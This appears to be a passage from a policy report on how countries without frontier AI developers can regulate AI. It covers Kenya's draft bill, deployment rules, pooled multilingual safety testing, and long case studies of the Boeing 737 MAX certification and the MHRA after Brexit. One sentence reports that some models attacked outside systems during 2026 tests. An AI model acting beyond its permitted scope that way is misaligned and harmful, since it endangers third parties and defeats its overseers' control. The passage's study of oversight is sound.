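Kenya has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but it has drafted one of the most demanding bills in the sample. The bill, introduced in the Senate in February 2026 and still in committee that summer, would require providers to assess the risks of their models. Kenya has no frontier developer, so for the most capable models those duties would fall on foreign companies.

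In Kenya, a new Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner would enforce the law, and a regulator would accredit AI auditors. This is a sensible design for a government that cannot afford its own version of AISI, because auditors would do most of the technical work. But the regulator would still have to judge which auditors are competent, and auditors would need access to the models. Kenya would also compete with the EU, which has a far larger budget, for the few people able to do the work.

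The commissioner would also have much less leverage than Brussels. A developer facing a costly audit in Kenya could withdraw its products, or keep offering them online from abroad and wait to see whether anyone acts. In Bach and Newman's terms, the bill would give the commissioner formal sanctioning authority without much expertise. South Korea has roughly the opposite problem, with expertise but not much sanctioning authority.

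Brazil, Nigeria and Chile have drafted similarly strict bills, and none has passed. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. The researchers note that three of these four countries rank in the lower half of their list by national weight, while richer countries with larger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary rules. They leave the explanation open. A government with no AI industry of its own may face less domestic lobbying when it drafts strict duties, but may also have less capacity to enact and enforce them.

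Brazil has had more success with a narrower target, the use of AI in its courts. The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, requires them to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours and to have their AI impact assessments audited. The council did not need authority over OpenAI or Google because these duties fall on judges and court officials who already answer to it.

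### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for countries outside the United States and China, thinks such governments should concentrate on this second kind of rule. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, the AI Act, the leading attempt to regulate developers from outside, has faltered through repeated delays, and enforcing it against American companies is politically fragile. He argues that international agreements will not bind a US government that treats control of domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He also argues that rules with effects abroad used to succeed partly because few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer true of AI.

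Leicht considers it both ineffective and counterproductive for countries that import AI models to try to constrain developers through domestic law. These countries already absorb much of the disruption from AI while capturing few of the gains, and he warns that a misguided pursuit of sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery". They can, however, usefully govern how companies and public bodies in their own territory use the models.

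The argument for regulating deployment is fairly strong, especially for smaller countries. A national regulator can oversee local hospitals, banks and courts, and often knows their sectors better than the developer does. Deployment rules also require less knowledge of how models work. In Chile, a consumer agency's recommendation, which industry at first resisted, has led commercial websites to identify their chatbots as AI.

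Governments can use their purchasing in the same way. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires checks before release and again after a major model update. Leicht distinguishes conditions like these, which ask any supplier for evidence, from conditions that favour domestic suppliers and could lead to protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no example of the second type in their sample.

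In reply, they partly concede Leicht's point. They found that these governments have already made most of the shift he recommends, since most of their provisions concern the use of AI by public bodies, platforms and supervised companies. Among outright prohibitions, 90 target a use and 24 target a capability. They add that governments without frontier developers can still build systems that support international agreements, such as testing and incident reporting, even if they cannot write treaties that constrain the laboratories. A government can attach consequences to the findings of an existing evaluation body by changing domestic law, without US consent.

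The evidence does not show whether the shift to regulating deployment is wise, because a count of provisions measures what governments have done, not whether it works. Deployers also cannot control some risks. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends largely on its training and safety tuning. A ban on making such images can be enforced only after someone breaks it. The models that attacked outside systems during tests in 2026 had no deployer. Existing regulators also tend to keep their existing reporting triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone.

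Leicht's advice therefore fits Kenya better than the EU. Kenya has little chance of changing a developer's conduct alone, and its few inspectors would probably do more good in Kenyan hospitals. The EU has a large market, legal powers already in force and an Office that has begun to use them. His claim that enforcement is politically fragile is plausible in the EU too, but if the Commission stops trying to enforce its rules, smaller countries will lose the only regulator outside the host countries that might influence the model itself.

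### Whether EU rules change the model or the paperwork

Smaller countries gain from the EU's efforts to the extent that developers cannot confine their compliance to Europe, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. Switzerland has no AI statute of its own, and an expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed this to reliance on the AI Act's effects abroad. Norway is in effect relying on them too while it waits.

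Christoph argues that companies can meet AI rules by changing only their paperwork in each jurisdiction, and that privacy law is a poor guide to AI. Companies complied with privacy law by rebuilding the systems that collect, store and process personal data, and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Christoph thinks AI rules mostly require no such rebuilding. Schwab and colleagues contrast this with Iradukunda's 2025 argument that the EU's Code of Practice affects the model itself.

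How much a foreign regulator's rules protect people in an importing country depends on which part of a developer's work they cover. Protection against theft and rules for containing a model during tests cannot sensibly vary by customer, so people in Nairobi benefit if the EU's AI Office makes a company improve them. Changes made in training are also expensive to confine to one market. Filters and monitoring added around a finished model are easier to vary, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company could in principle vary these safeguards by country too, though it would need a reason to run the weaker version.

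Documents are the easiest part of regulation to keep within one jurisdiction. A developer that sends the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report has no duty to send it to Nkom, the Norwegian regulator, so Norway may get a safer model without the evidence needed to check that it is safer. A country that trusts the AI Office can accept this, but it does not build the country's own competence.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk might eventually require changes to the model, but only if the EU specifies them early enough. When guidance is late, companies build separate compliance arrangements for each jurisdiction, which are then costly to unify. A slow or understaffed AI Office therefore makes companies more likely to keep EU compliance separate from what they do elsewhere. The EU probably changes some of what developers do everywhere, chiefly security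 and testing, but much less than its full list of duties would suggest.

While the Act applies in Sweden but not in Norway, researchers could test Christoph's position by comparing the safeguards on the same public model in both countries. They would need ordinary accounts and some care, but not the developer's permission. Finding no difference would be weak evidence against his position, since companies may treat the two countries as one market, but a clear difference would strongly support it.

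### Pooled testing

A small government can also gain expertise by sharing the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, connects public testing bodies in several countries. Kenya is a member, alongside governments with far more resources, such as the UK and Japan.

In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on answering in several languages, and on whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The exercise was a pilot of testing methods and did not address biological or cyber risks. The institutes did not need privileged access to Llama because it is an open-weight model.

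A later exercise, led by Singapore and published in 2025, was more useful to countries that import their models. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Malay, covering privacy, violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. They found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. They also checked automated grading against human judgement and found that the automated grader's reliability varied. A developer in California has little commercial reason to check how its model refuses a dangerous request in Kiswahili, and a British tester is unlikely to do it well. Importing countries where Kiswahili is spoken have knowledge of the language that the developer lacks.

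Such work also builds absorptive capacity, because staff learn by running tests as well as reading the results. The cost is modest when the models are open and the members share their prompts and software. But the exercises have so far provided little evidence of whether the network could test a closed frontier model before release. The developer would have to agree to give several governments access, each with its own security arrangements, and the American order of June 2026 showed that the host government can stop foreign access overnight. The members with the most staff and computing power would probably also choose the tests, and Iradukunda warns that such partnerships let the better-resourced side set the agenda.

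The network cannot make a developer fix anything, since nearly all its members' institutes lack that power at home. To get round this for serious incidents, Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could keep a database of them, classified as in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the AI Office, which can demand information and order changes. Kenya might then report a failure in Kiswahili that no one in Europe had noticed, and the Office could act on it if the same model was on sale in the EU. Kenya would depend on the Office's willingness to take up the case, but the Office would get evidence it could not easily collect itself.

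## The Boeing 737 MAX: what aviation regulators abroad saw and missed

Aviation regulators share far more work than the AI testing institutes do. An airline in Norway or Brazil can fly an American aircraft because its regulator accepts, after some checking, most of the American regulator's work. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of this arrangement failing.

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety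 Agency (EASA) approved it the same month, and Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, evaluated it in October 2017.

### How a regulator approves a foreign aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for a new airliner design. *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of American and European practice by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that the certificate means the design meets standards for airworthiness, noise and emissions. The regulator where the manufacturer is based does most of the certification work, so the FAA certifies Boeing's aircraft and EASA certifies those of Airbus. A company that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one, as Boeing did for the MAX, the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show that the parts it had changed, and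 any parts those changes affected, met modern standards. Much of the rest could stay under older standards.

When an airline abroad wants the aircraft, its own country's regulator validates the FAA's certificate. The regulator must establish that the aircraft meets its own standards but need not repeat all the original checks, so it relies partly on the FAA's work. A 2008 agreement governs the process between the United States and the EU. For the simplest approvals, each side accepts the other's certificate without any technical work. For larger projects, EASA explains, the validating authority draws up a work plan, chooses what to examine according to risk, and otherwise relies as far as possible on the other side's findings. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), arrangements in place since May 2011 had progressively reduced EASA's involvement in projects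 that the FAA approved.

The FAA also delegates part of its own work. It can authorise a manufacturer to set up a unit of its own employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them a larger pool of experts, and EASA relies on Airbus staff in a similar way. GAO found that the FAA checks that the final package is complete and reviews the high-risk decisions, but does not customarily re-examine the technical basis for them. EASA told GAO that its engineers do re-examine the technical basis for items they select by risk. GAO could not tell whether either system produces safer aircraft.

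### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and other aerodynamic changes. Without software, it might have failed the certification rules on handling at high speed, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing therefore added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, so that the control column felt heavier to the pilot as the nose rose. The FAA set up the review after the crashes, with 28 members drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities.

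Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, in which a test pilot steadily tightens a steep turn. Airline pilots have little reason to fly them. Test flights then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near the stall, the point at which the wing loses lift, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and ordinary straight flight. MCAS could then operate while an airliner was climbing away from an airport. Boeing did not describe the change in its certification plans or in some of the safety documents it submitted.

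MCAS relied on a single reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure it, but one faulty vane was enough to set MCAS off. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane showed 74.5 degrees while the right showed 15.3. The vanes had not changed since the 737 NG, and Boeing did not count them as affected by the new software. The Changed Product Rule therefore did not bring them back under review, even though MCAS now depended on them.

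Boeing expected the crew to deal with any malfunction within about four seconds, one to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. The reviewers found no study that supported the four-second figure, which comes from old guidance for test pilots who know which fault to expect. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots were expecting. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the automatic trim after it had pushed the nose down three times, and landed safely. Recovery was possible, but it depended on the crew working out what was happening amid several simultaneous alarms.

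Boeing's safety calculation also contained a questionable step. The rules allowed a probability of at most 10^-7 for an MCAS failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous". Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10^-3, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the unusual flight conditions where the failure would be that serious. The system could therefore fail with a probability of 10^-4 and still meet the limit. The reviewers objected that the 10^-3 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, which was never meant for this purpose. An engineer would have to read the full assessment and know where the figure came from to notice the problem.

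### What the FAA knew

The FAA was far closer to Boeing than any foreign regulator was, but its office for overseeing the company had only 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The Boeing unit that did work delegated by the FAA had about 1,500 people. The FAA office had about two technical staff for each of five Boeing programmes, and some of these staff were new to the work.

At the start of the MAX project, the FAA delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing's unit. It later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept. The reviewers concluded that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and limited involvement left it unable to independently assess Boeing's work on the function. They believed closer involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though they did not object to delegation itself.

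Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in fragments, and no certification document explained how the whole function worked. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Boeing also decided to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the function either.

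Reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA. Company procedures required these employees to try to settle a problem internally before taking it to the FAA's engineers. This fits the argument about capture only loosely, since the pressure the reviewers described was on Boeing's own staff.

Little of the knowledge the FAA lacked was tacit. The size of the stabiliser movement, the dependence on one vane and the assumed reaction time were all in Boeing's files, and the FAA had the legal right to request them and staff who could have understood them. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's specialists had known these details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser, which would probably have exposed the danger. The pessimist expects a domestic regulator to learn through routine casework, but in this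 project much of that work, and the learning that came with it, had moved to Boeing's employees.

The reviewers also questioned whether complying with every rule is enough. They warned that as systems become more complicated, the rules will not cover every way the parts can interact. Some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without much sense of the safety reasons for them. An AI regulator that checks a developer's report against a list could make the same mistake, particularly if the list was written for earlier models.

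### Did Brazil see the danger?

On 13 March 2019 Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, grounded the MAX. It said that in an evaluation published in January 2018, its specialists had identified differences between the 737 models and requested training on MCAS. Airlines had to prove that their pilots had done the training before they could start flying the aircraft. ANAC has experience evaluating airliners because it certifies those made by Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer. Its claim seems to show that a foreign regulator caught something the FAA had missed.

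In October 2017 ANAC sent a small team to Miami to assess the proposed training for pilots moving from the 737-800 to the MAX and decide how much they needed. The team did not review the aircraft's design. ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021), a revised edition of that evaluation, lists dozens of differences between the two aircraft in a table that, according to a note, Boeing proposed and ANAC validated. MCAS has one line in the table. It is listed as changing neither the aircraft's flight characteristics nor the pilots' procedures, and as requiring level B training, which can be a lecture, a video or a computer course. The line for a relocated nose-wheel steering switch has the same entries.

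The 2021 edition came out after the redesign, so the 2018 wording may have differed, but ANAC is unlikely to have rated MCAS as more serious before the crashes than after them. Under the 2021 edition, pilots must use a full flight simulator to practise an MCAS activation and a falsely high angle-of-attack reading during take-off. A regulator that had understood the danger in 2017 would have wanted similar training, and would also have asked why MCAS depended on one vane.

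ANAC therefore seems to have recorded an item from Boeing's list. This had some value because Brazilian pilots were told that MCAS existed, which many pilots elsewhere were not. But ANAC did not learn from the training that the design was unsafe. Gol, the only Brazilian airline with the MAX, kept flying it after the Lion Air crash and stopped on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash.

The example also shows that regulators may name a hazard in their records without understanding it. The same caution applies to the hundreds of AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted.

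### What Europe examined in 2017

EASA was arguably the foreign regulator best equipped to judge the MAX. It certifies Airbus's airliners, including the A320 family, the 737's direct rival. Boeing applied to EASA in June 2012, at the same time as it applied to the FAA, so EASA had almost five years to review the aircraft.

According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency's team concentrated on the main novelties highlighted to it, such as the new engines, electronically controlled wing spoilers and new cockpit displays. It also looked at unreliable airspeed readings, cybersecurity, wiring rules and damage from burst tyres. MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to EASA as either new or critical.

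EASA's explanation is plausible, because the FAA had not grasped the importance of MCAS and so could hardly have explained it to EASA. But it is EASA's account of its own failure, and it is incomplete. Problems later emerged in two of the subjects on EASA's original list, airspeed and wiring. After the crashes, simulator tests showed that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do at once. Engineers also found that the stabiliser's control wiring did not meet the rules on physical separation, so damage to one bundle could make the stabiliser move by itself. EASA may have examined other aspects of these subjects in 2017, but evidently it could miss a fault in an area it had chosen to check.

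A validating regulator can't rate the risk of a feature it doesn't know about, which is a weakness of choosing what to examine by risk. The less it investigates for itself, the more its choices depend on someone else's description of the product. The EU's AI Office is in a similar position when it reads a developer's safety report and decides which parts to ask follow-up questions about.

### From the first crash to the grounding

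By 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the regulators had a second chance. Boeing warned airlines that a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor could make the aircraft trim itself nose-down. The same day, the FAA issued an emergency directive stating that input from a single sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and make the aircraft hard to control. The directive told airlines to add instructions for pilots, and EASA endorsed it that day.

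From then on, every regulator had been told about the single sensor. They still had to judge whether ordinary crews could follow the instructions in time. EASA had the experience to test this with pilots in a simulator, but it and the other authorities accepted the FAA's answer until the second crash, four months later. This failure is more troubling than the one in 2017 because it did not depend on anything hidden in Boeing's files.

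Grounding the aircraft in March 2019 took much less expertise. China ordered its airlines to stop flying it on 11 March, and EASA banned it from European airspace on the 12th, including flights by foreign airlines. Canada, Brazil and the United States followed on the 13th. Two similar crashes of a nearly new model within five months were reason enough. Every country has legal control over its own airspace, so an authority that has never certified an airliner can use this power as effectively as the FAA can.

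Deciding when the aircraft was safe to fly again was much harder. The authorities of the United States, the EU, Canada and Brazil worked on the redesign together, and all four have aircraft manufacturers at home. No authority without a domestic airliner maker appears to have reviewed the new design in comparable depth. Some countries waited for EASA's decision before lifting their own bans, which was sensible and shows how far confidence in the FAA had fallen.

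The Joint Authorities Technical Review is the closest test of what other countries could do. Its members included specialists from Australia, Indonesia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The team met for four weeks in total and spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification files, so these countries clearly had people who could take part in serious technical criticism. But the FAA asked the team to examine the original certification and excluded the return to service, and the findings do not show which country's specialists contributed what. Even this invited team did not see everything, partly because of US export controls, the same kind of law that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026.

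Norway has no airliner manufacturer and pools aircraft certification with the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland through EASA. In June 2017, Norwegian Air Shuttle became the first European airline to receive a MAX. Norway thus shared in EASA's mistake, but two years later it also had EASA's specialists working on its behalf, a team it could not easily have assembled alone.

### EASA's own review

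According to Wings, EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return soon after the grounding. Investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to complete its own extended design review, and MAX pilots had to be adequately trained. The third condition was the main break with past practice. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency set to re-certify 737 MAX* notes that EASA insisted on reviewing safety-critical parts that it had not examined itself during the original certification.

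About 20 experts worked on the MAX for about 20 months, according to EASA. They first asked why the aircraft needed MCAS. Flight tests showed that without it the MAX did not fully meet the rules on handling margins, but remained stable and could land safely. The team then looked for every fault that could push the nose down, whether or not MCAS was involved. It audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, the supplier of the flight control computer, to check whether they followed their own safety processes.

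Beyond MCAS, the review covered the autopilot, the cockpit displays, the alerts and the hazard analyses for six systems. EASA pilots flew some of Boeing's failure scenarios in the simulator and got different results from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would recognise certain autopilot faults in half a second. EASA thought this unproven, so it assumed one second and raised the minimum height for using the autopilot accordingly. It also prohibited a type of high-precision approach because Boeing had not suitably tested the effects of a sensor failure during one.

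None of these problems outside the stabiliser controls made the aircraft too dangerous to fly, but they convinced EASA that the weak methods behind MCAS had also been used elsewhere. Boeing agreed to change its safety processes for future versions of the 737.

In its review, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of trim failure, because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It disclosed this and planned to finish the work later. This kind of reliance is much safer than the reliance of 2017, because EASA knew which check it had not made and why.

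The redesigned software no longer lets a single faulty vane cause the kind of dive seen in the accidents. EASA also asked for a third source of angle-of-attack data, a "synthetic sensor" that calculates the angle in software. Patrick Ky, then its executive director, told Fortune (2020) that this would take 20 to 24 months. EASA let the aircraft fly again without it, on condition that Boeing build the improvement into the 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, and add it to aircraft already in service.

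Europe's market gave EASA the leverage to insist on changes to the MAX's sensor system. The result also fits Bradford's point about non-divisibility, since Boeing had little reason to build one system for Europeans and another for everyone else. An aircraft's hardware and flight software are expensive to vary by country, as is a frontier model's training. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's approval of the 737-10 triggered new safety requirements across the whole MAX fleet.

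Brazil made a comparable effort but applied the FAA's conditions. ANAC assigned about twenty engineers and pilots to the redesign from April 2019, and they joined the American, European and Canadian authorities in testing the new software and training. ANAC lifted its ban on 25 November 2020, days after the FAA published its approval. Its staff may have studied the design and agreed with the FAA, or they may have deferred to it on the points where EASA did not. A regulator can reasonably accept another's conclusion if it has done enough work of its own.

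### The price of checking again

EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, more than 22 months after grounding it and almost ten weeks after the FAA published its approval. Boeing needed most of that time to fix the aircraft, which the FAA also required. The extra ten weeks are a better measure of the delay that Europe's independence caused for airlines and passengers, though EASA's questions may also have lengthened the earlier work.

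Twenty people working on nothing else for 20 months would put in 400 person-months. That is a lot of work for one aircraft type, but not a large amount for the EU. The same effort would occupy all 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit for more than ten months, during which developers would release several more frontier models.

The delays to later Boeing models are longer, and it is harder to say who caused them. Boeing introduced the 737-10 in 2017, and the FAA certified it on 20 October 2026 after repeated technical and regulatory hurdles (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service*, 2026). Boeing expects to deliver the first ones in 2027. In early December EASA and Transport Canada were still completing their own validation, including checks of the safety features they had demanded after the crashes. Canadian pilots had been flying the aircraft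 near Seattle, and Transport Canada expected to finish early in 2027 (Johnsson and Slutsken, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, 2026). Foreign validation has therefore added a few months to a delay of many years. The improvement that EASA expected in about two years has taken six, because EASA had tied it to an aircraft that was late.

EASA has also involved itself more closely in the Boeing 777X, a new version of Boeing's large twin-engined airliner. Massy-Beresford and Flottau write in *EASA Executive Director Guillermet Stresses Strong Ties With FAA* that the certification campaigns for several Boeing models, including this one, had been complicated and "sometimes contentious" by the time Florian Guillermet succeeded Ky. In May 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, suggested that certification would come in 2027, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator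 Outlines Path to 777X Certification in 2027* (2026). It is too early to judge whether EASA's closer scrutiny has made the 777X safer, and disputes between the two regulators show only that EASA is examining the aircraft.

The two agencies have since been repairing their relationship. At a joint conference in June 2026, they promised more collaboration, transparency and trust (FAA, 2026), and Guillermet called validating the 737-10 a top priority. The agencies are also working on an agreement to share certification and risk data, which the trade publication AirInsight considers the most important detail.

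EASA can probably do less of its own checking than in 2019, depending on what its agreement with the FAA covers. Before the crashes, it relied on the FAA's conclusions and on what others chose to highlight. If it can now see the underlying safety analyses, it still has a chance of noticing another flaw like MCAS. If the agencies merely trust each other more, they will have restored the arrangement that failed. They are under pressure to do so because repeating tests takes up manufacturers' time and regulators' staff, and the benefit is invisible in any year without a disaster.

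### A domestic industry and a competent regulator

The FAA had every source of knowledge that the pessimist's argument depends on, yet it misunderstood the most dangerous part of the aircraft. Regulators in Europe and Brazil also missed the danger, even though both places had their own aircraft industries, so a domestic industry is not enough to ensure that a regulator will recognize such a danger.

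A domestic aircraft industry may still be very useful to a regulator. EASA could assign 20 specialists to the MAX because it had built up that expertise over years of certifying Airbus's aircraft. It could not have recruited and trained them while the MAX was grounded. All four authorities that worked on the redesign had similar expertise to draw on. This fits what Cohen and Levinthal wrote about prior knowledge, and it is the best evidence in the MAX case for pessimism about regulating without a domestic industry.

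EASA's expertise was no help in understanding MCAS until its staff opened the files and flew the simulator. That expertise was probably much the same in 2017 as in 2019, but by 2019 EASA was doing more of its own work on the 737 MAX and was readier to doubt the FAA. Hindsight also helped, since everybody knew by then where to start looking. But hindsight about MCAS does not explain why EASA questioned the autopilot's recognition times or the tests for precision approaches.

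EASA may have been more demanding because it was outside the United States, as the argument about capture predicts. A less flattering possibility is that a European agency has less to lose when Airbus's main competitor is late. The faults were real whatever the motive, but an American manufacturer could fairly ask whether EASA would have been as thorough with an Airbus.

The MAX case doesn't show whether a regulator can build this kind of skill by working only on foreign products. The authorities of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had specialists good enough to join the 2019 review, but they did not assess the redesign on their own, so nobody knows how well they would have done.

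## British medicines and aviation regulators after leaving the EU agencies

EASA's review of the 737 MAX doesn't show how much a regulator gains from having an industry nearby and how much from handling that industry's applications. Brexit comes closer to separating the two, because Britain kept its drug companies and most of its aerospace engineers while two respected regulators lost their roles in work that European agencies handle for all their members. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) lost its role between 2017 and 2020. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) handed the certification of aircraft designs to EASA from 2003 and took it back on 1 January 2021.

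If a domestic industry is enough to keep a regulator competent, both agencies should have managed leaving the EU agencies easily. If competence depends on a steady supply of real cases, the MHRA should have weakened over several years and the CAA should have had to rebuild its skills. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic and budget cuts came in the same years, and Brexit caused part of the cuts.

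### The MHRA's share of European work

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) handles most new types of medicine for the EU, but national regulators do much of the scientific work. For each application, an EMA committee appoints one of them as rapporteur to lead the assessment and another as co-rapporteur. Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator Has Key Role in One in Four EU-Wide Approvals* reports that the UK had led or co-led the assessment of one in four of the more than 900 human medicines that the EU had approved in this way. The procedure began in 1995, so British assessors had a leading role in about ten successful applications a year.

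Serving as rapporteur was excellent training for British assessors, because a rapporteur reads the company's data, decides what to ask, and defends its conclusions to experts from other countries. The drugs came from companies all over the world, so the assessors learned about foreign products as well as British ones. The MHRA was also paid £14.5 million for EMA assessments, advice and inspections in 2016–17, according to Informa Connect, a little under a tenth of its trading income.

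Britain was getting almost no new assessment work from the EMA well before it left the EU. An assessment takes many months, and the EMA did not want a British rapporteur on a case that would finish after the exit date, then set for March 2019. Pink Sheet's *Brexit Already Affecting UK Regulator's Role In Marketing Authorizations* (2017) reports that stakeholders heard at an EMA meeting that the UK would soon be unable to lead new assessments. *MHRA Finances Hit by Brexit-Triggered Drop in Income From EMA* (Taylor, 2019) reports that in 2018–19 Britain had a role in only one new application, as co-rapporteur, and that the EMA later gave that role to another country. The MHRA's income from external customers fell by 5.6% that year, and the health department covered the loss with an extra £6 million.

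That year is a useful baseline because it came after the MHRA had lost almost all its new European cases but before the pandemic and the staff cuts. According to the MHRA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018/19* (2019), it assessed 99% of new UK-only licence applications within 150 days and every clinical trial application within 30. It assessed applications for first-in-human and other Phase I trials in about 12 days on average. Losing the European cases did no visible damage in the first year, as might be expected, because the people who had worked on them were still there.

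### The COVID-19 vaccine

On 2 December 2020 the MHRA became the first regulator in the world to approve an mRNA vaccine, developed by BioNTech of Germany and Pfizer of the United States. The FDA followed nine days later and the EMA on 21 December. The MHRA acted under EU medicines law, which the UK was still applying that month, although some ministers credited Brexit for the early approval. That law let any member state authorise a medicine temporarily in an emergency, but EU members chose to wait for the EMA.

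The MHRA was quick because its assessors reviewed the data as the companies produced them, instead of waiting for a complete file. They were judging a new type of product from abroad, in an emergency, three years after the EMA had stopped sending them new work. This is strong evidence that the MHRA's competence survived that long, but weaker evidence about how the MHRA would replace it, because most of the senior people involved had learned the work inside the European system.

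Unlike most regulators, the MHRA also had its own research institute. The National Institute for Biological Standards and Control tests batches of vaccines and blood products, and it makes over 90% of the international standards that laboratories use to check biological medicines. In 2026 the institute's scientists found that a batch of a blood-clotting medicine fell short of the British potency specification, which the manufacturer had not noticed, according to the MHRA's *Board Meeting Held in Public* (2026). Cohen and Levinthal would expect an organisation with its own research to cope better than most when it has fewer outside sources of knowledge.

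This model is expensive, though. In 2024–25 the MHRA's research cost £55.8 million and brought in £24.8 million, according to its annual accounts (MHRA, 2025). Licensing medicines, which most people would consider the agency's main job, cost £51.1 million. A smaller country copying this model would have to fund both.

### Staff cuts and backlogs

In 2021 the MHRA confirmed that it would cut around 20% of its workforce. It had employed an average of 1,182 permanent staff and 206 others in 2020–21, and expected to lose about 300 jobs, according to Civil Service World's *Medicines regulator MHRA to cut hundreds of jobs*. Leaked documents cited in Pink Sheet's *UK Regulator To Lose 20% Of Staff In Post-Brexit Cost-Cutting Plans* included a forecast that income could fall by 15–20% while operating costs rose by £7–9 million a year. A senior official later privately put the lost revenue at £30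 million, according to PoliticsHome's *Brexit Has Left A £30m Funding Black Hole At Medicines Regulator*. That is twice what the EMA had been paying, but the MHRA had also lost fees from licences it processed for several EU countries at once.

Singh, summarising a Financial Times report for Reuters, mentions a squeeze on government funding as another reason for the MHRA's job cuts, besides Brexit. The MHRA also pointed to a critical review of medicines safety by Julia Cumberlege, a Conservative peer, which had called for "substantial revision" of the agency, according to Chemistry World's *MHRA to cut 300 jobs amid financial pressures arising from Brexit*.

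Pharmaphorum's *MHRA cuts could affect UK regulatory decisions, say unions* reports that five trade unions told the health secretary the cuts would lead to long delays or the "rubber stamping" of EU decisions. Backlogs later built up in clinical trials and licensing. The MHRA did not get trials back within their legal deadlines until September 2023, and it did not clear the licensing backlog until the 2024–25 financial year.

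EU countries authorised clinical trials nationally, so leaving the EMA did not change how much trial work the MHRA had. The trial backlog therefore had little to do with lost European cases. The pandemic, which pulled assessors on to urgent work, and the loss of staff are much better explanations. Brexit contributed mainly by reducing the MHRA's budget.

The causes of the licensing delays are harder to separate because Brexit also created more licensing work. Companies that had relied on one EU licence now needed a British one as well, and the MHRA had to convert existing EU licences into national ones. It did this with fewer staff, just after a pandemic, so nobody can say how much each problem lengthened the queue.

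The agency cleared its backlogs even though the European cases never came back. Staff numbers had reached 1,416 by the 2023–24 accounts, 1,553 in March 2025 and the equivalent of about 1,603 full-time posts in May 2026, with another 161 vacant. The agency evidently replaced the people it lost, though these totals don't show how experienced the replacements were. The recovery suggests that the backlogs came mostly from a shortage of assessors' time, which money can fix, and much less from a loss of knowledge.

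The MHRA has not regained all of its earlier speed. In July 2026 it was promising to restore a 14-day timeline for the first review of Phase I trials by the end of the year, but that review took 12 days on average in 2018–19. It also now aims to decide national licence applications within 210 days. The earlier target was 150 days, although that covered only the assessment, so the two are not strictly comparable. However, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* reports that approval times fell from 91 days in 2018 to 41 in June 2025. The 91 days must include steps outside the MHRA's control, since the agency was already finishing its own assessments within 30 days in 2018–19.

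### Relying on other regulators' approvals

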